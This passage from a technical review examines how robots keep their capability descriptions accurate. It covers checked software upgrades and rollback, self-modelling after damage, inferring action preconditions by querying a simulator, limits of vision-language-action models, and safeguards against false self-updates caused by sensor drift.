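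Qin and colleagues tested the system on a simulated arm with 18 good upgrades and 24 deliberately faulty ones. The four checks accepted all the good upgrades and stopped 18 of the faulty ones. The other six fell just inside the thresholds. One kind raised the rate of abnormal events by 4 percentage points when the threshold was 5. Later stages caught these six. Of all the regressions found in the simulation and shadow stages, 40% showed up only in shadow mode.

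The next table gives results after six rounds of upgrades, averaged over 15 runs.

| | No upgrades | Immediate upgrades | Checked upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Upgrades that led to unsafe behaviour | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Runs of a task that broke a rule | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The checks clearly made upgrading safer, but they may have left little reason to upgrade. Immediate upgrades raised task completion by 7.4 points and checked upgrades by only 1.9, although success varied so much between runs that the difference is not statistically significant.

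A second test suggests that the system also rejected good upgrades. Under three other sets of rules, from lenient ones for simulation to strict ones for work near people, it stopped every faulty version but had an error rate of 54% to 64%. The paper labels this a false-accept rate, which can't be right if no faulty version got through. It also attributes the increase to stricter rules rejecting more versions, including good ones. So the system probably blocked more than half of the good upgrades in this test.

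Rollback worked in about 80% of 240 attempts, after disturbances such as sensor noise and delayed motors. It would probably work less often on a physical robot. A simulator can restore an earlier state instantly, but a real arm may be pressing against a shelf or holding a glass when the old version takes over. The people who designed the checks also planted the faults, which may have made them easier to find than real ones.

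### Robots that re-estimate their own bodies

A leg can break in the field, where upgrade checks won't catch the change. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson demonstrated a four-legged robot that could work out its own shape. The robot made a movement, measured how its body tilted, and generated 15 candidate models of itself that could explain the result. It then searched for the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, performed that movement, and revised the models. After 16 movements, it used the best model to plan how to walk. When the robot lost the lower part of a leg, it used the same process to detect that the leg was shorter, and it found a new gait.

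Choosing movements this way identified the robot's shape more reliably than moving at random. It also reduced the number of risky experiments. As Bongard told Scientific American, a planetary rover cannot try hundreds of thousands of movements, because "it may damage itself further or fall off a cliff".

Before the robot walked, Cully and colleagues used software to simulate millions of gaits and kept about 13,000 good ones, arranged by how long each leg touches the ground. After damage, the robot tries a gait that should be fast, measures its speed with a depth camera, and updates its predictions for similar gaits. If a gait that relies on the broken leg is slow, the robot also lowers its predictions for others like it, so it needs few trials.

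| Condition | Usual gait | After adapting (median) |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 0.24 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| One leg half its length | 0.04 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| One leg without power | 0.03 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| One leg missing | 0.04 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 m/s | 0.17 m/s |

In the four damaged conditions, the robot typically needed about a minute and eight trials. The researchers also gave an eight-jointed arm 14 different faults, such as a joint stuck at 45° or permanently offset by 45°. The arm had to drop a ball into a bin, and it usually got within 5 cm of the centre in less than 30 seconds.

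This is very good evidence that a robot can regain a skill quickly, but the method doesn't identify what broke. The robot walks again while its capability description still lists six working legs, so a checker would keep approving plans that need the missing leg. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) explains that methods that build a model of the robot need more data than methods that only adjust the controller, but can handle larger changes. Methods that only adjust the controller often assume that the damaged robot still behaves much like the simulation.

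The more recent *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (Hu, Lin and Lipson, 2023; journal version 2025) builds the model from video. One ordinary camera recorded 12,000 images of a small four-jointed arm in different positions, and neural networks learned from them to predict which points in space the arm occupies for any set of joint angles. The robot could then use this self-model to plan paths around obstacles without a URDF file.

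The researchers replaced one of the arm's links with a bent one to imitate an overload. The camera images no longer matched the model's predictions, which revealed the damage. They then retrained the model on between 10 and 10,000 new images, and its predictions moved back towards the arm's real shape. They measured recovery by the amount of new data rather than by time, so the result is hard to compare with Cully's one minute.

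A checker would also benefit from knowing what kind of damage has occurred. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021) identifies the kind of damage in a separate step between detecting a change and updating the model, though its setup needed several calibrated depth cameras. A camera on the robot can be enough to detect a fault. In *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022) used one on a 12-jointed legged robot, which detected damaged parts and changed how it moved.

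A model of the arm's shape can correct a reach or collision check but not a load limit, because a motor that has lost a third of its strength looks the same on video as a new one. To detect the weakness, the robot would need to measure motor current or joint torque while lifting a known weight.

### Inferring capabilities from outside

If a robot's software is closed, its owner may not be able to add a self-model. *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019) shows how an outsider can reconstruct each action's preconditions and effects by testing. The paper's program needs the robot's list of commands, a simulator that the robot's software can control, and a vocabulary of facts that the user understands, such as "the package is at the depot".

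Trying every possible description would be hopeless. With only two actions and five facts, there are 7¹⁰, or about 282 million. Each fact can be required to be true, required to be false or irrelevant before an action, and can become true, become false or stay the same afterwards. That makes nine combinations for each fact and action, and the program leaves out two in which the action would have no effect on the fact. It narrows down the rest as follows:

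1. It picks one open question, such as whether "load the truck" requires the package to be at the depot.
2. It writes models that differ only in their answer to that question.
3. It uses a planner to find a starting state and a sequence of actions for which two of the models predict different results.
4. The robot's software runs the sequence in the simulator, and the program records how many steps it completed and the final state.
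5. The program discards an answer that conflicts with this result, along with every more detailed model that contains it.
6. If the software stopped partway, an unknown precondition may be the reason. The program finds a state in which the failed action works, then varies the facts to see which ones matter.
7. It moves on to the next question until none remain.

For example, the program might command the robot to load the same package into the same truck twice. The robot completes the first load and stops, with the package in the truck. So loading must require a condition that the first load made false, namely that the package is at the depot.

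On ten standard planning problems, the program needed between 17 and 535 queries. The largest problem, a card game with 100 possible facts and ten actions, took about 2.2 seconds per query, or 20 minutes in total. Verma and colleagues also prove that the program always finishes and that every model it returns behaves the same as the robot's real one.

The proof assumes that the user's facts are enough to describe the robot's behaviour. If the vocabulary has no fact about weight, no number of queries will reveal a load limit. The answers also come from a simulator, so they describe the robot's software and its simulated body. A worn suction cup would go unnoticed unless somebody ran the queries on the physical robot. Running 535 queries there would take far longer, and some failures would cause damage.

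### Updating a known model

Learning a new description from scratch after every change would be wasteful if most of the old one is still right. Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava (2022), in *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents*, start from the old model and a few observations of the robot since the change. Their example is a rover that could collect rock samples whenever its battery was at least half full. After an update, it needs a full battery, and mission planners who don't know this will send it on trips that fail.

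The program first looks for observations that contradict the old model. If the rover does something that was impossible under that model, it has gained an ability. A lost ability is harder to spot because the rover simply stops using it. If the rover normally takes the shortest route to a goal, a longer plan than expected suggests that a shortcut has stopped working. The program can also query the rover directly, for example about what happens when it tries to collect a rock with a half-full battery. If the rover completes no steps, the precondition for collecting a rock must have changed. The program then queries only the parts of the model that may be wrong, so the number of queries grows with the size of the change.

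Lost abilities matter more for safety than new ones, because a description that still lists a lost ability causes false accepts, while one that omits a new ability causes false rejects. Watching the robot during normal work is therefore not enough, and somebody also has to test old abilities on purpose.

Nayyar and colleagues assume that the program can observe every relevant fact and that an action always has the same result in the same state. But a physical gripper's results vary. If it drops one bottle in 20, a single failed test could lead the program to record bottles as impossible to hold.

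### Learned controllers with no written limits

That assumption is a particular problem for vision-language-action models (VLAs), since nobody writes down preconditions for them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) is the model card for a VLA that runs on the robot's own computer. Google DeepMind tested how well the model adapted to two robots introduced only in the last stage of its training. With more hours of data per task, success rose from 6.7% to 53.3% on the SO101 arm and from 24.4% to 75.6% on a Dexmate robot. The previous version reached only 6.7% and 33.3%.

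A developer can now give a new robot a skill with much less engineering than before. But Quartey's capability–assurance gap appears here too, because a checker can't tell from a 75.6% success rate whether the failures came from heavy objects, shiny ones or ones near the edge of the arm's reach.

The model card does give some general limits. Google DeepMind evaluated the model mainly on standing robots with two arms, and the card does not cover the risks of mobile robots or whole-body control. It also lists unfamiliar tasks and robots with many joints as known weaknesses. These limits can help someone choose a robot, but they are too broad for checking whether a robot can do a particular lift.

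Measuring the limits takes many trials. To be 95% confident that a skill works at least 95% of the time under one set of conditions, a tester needs 59 successes in a row. Testing five weights at five distances would take 1,475 trials, and further training could make the results out of date. A tester could save trials by assuming that a lift that works with 4 kg will also work with 2 kg, but that may not be true of a learned controller.

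Qin and colleagues suggest treating each new version of such a model as one large skill and running the same upgrade checks on it. This would show whether the new version does worse than the old one on the tested tasks, but it would not produce a list of limits. Google DeepMind recommends adding other protections, including a reasoning model for semantic hazards, conventional software for collisions, balance and force, and safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. With these, a developer can enforce a torque limit without knowing everything the VLA can do, although the conventional software still needs an accurate description of the arm.

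### When the robot learns something false

Automatic updates can also replace a correct description with a wrong one. Suppose the suction arm's pressure sensor drifts and shows a stronger vacuum than the cup has. The robot may calculate that the cup seals better than before, raise its load limit above the engineer's safer figure and start dropping boxes.

Self-models learned from video are vulnerable to this kind of error. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra, 2025) tested Hu, Lin and Lipson's method, which picks out the robot by colour against a plain white background. With two grey pigeons and a roof in the background, the software marked parts of the roof as robot. The overlap between the area it marked and the real robot was 0.15, where 1 is perfect. A different way of separating the robot from the background raised this to 0.67.

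Blur and other image noise made the self-model's error three to five times larger. If the normal error is about 0.006, as it was after the researchers filtered the noisy images, the error with noise was roughly 0.018 to 0.03. Reusing the stored image with the most similar joint angles gave an error of 0.010, so it would have been more accurate than the self-model on noisy images. Filtering removed almost all of the added error, but the researchers had added each kind of noise themselves and knew which filter to use.

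Lou and colleagues designed their body model with several safeguards against false updates. A new estimate must make good predictions in interactions that weren't used to produce it, and it must stay accurate wherever the old estimate worked. Repeated attempts at the same task in one episode do not count as independent evidence. If a question goes beyond the evidence, the model returns "unknown". Learning can never change the fixed limits on the robot's motion.

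The system also looks for other explanations before it attributes a failure to the body. If the robot detects no line when it draws with a pen, the pen may not be touching the paper, may have slipped in the grip, or may be dry, or the camera may not be able to see the line. The robot looks for an observation that would distinguish these cases, so that it doesn't try to correct a hand that was fine when the pen was dry.

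These rules are sensible but have had little testing. With updates switched on, the planner needed 29% to 53% fewer decisions for its fifth success on each task than for its first. Those figures leave out failed attempts, and the robot and its cameras stayed the same throughout. A better test would be to plant false measurements, as Qin and colleagues did with faulty upgrades, and count how many the system accepted.

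Independent trials also can't catch a fault that affects all of them. If the drifting pressure sensor supplies both the original measurements and the new ones, the wrong estimate will pass. The robot needs a second source of information, such as a test weight measured on a scale.

To limit the harm, the robot could be allowed to lower its load limit by itself but required to pass a test with a known weight before raising it. Most false updates would then cause false rejects instead of dropped boxes. Each sensor fault could lower the limit and only a test could raise it, so the robot would need regular tests to keep false rejects from building up, perhaps with a set of weights next to its charger.
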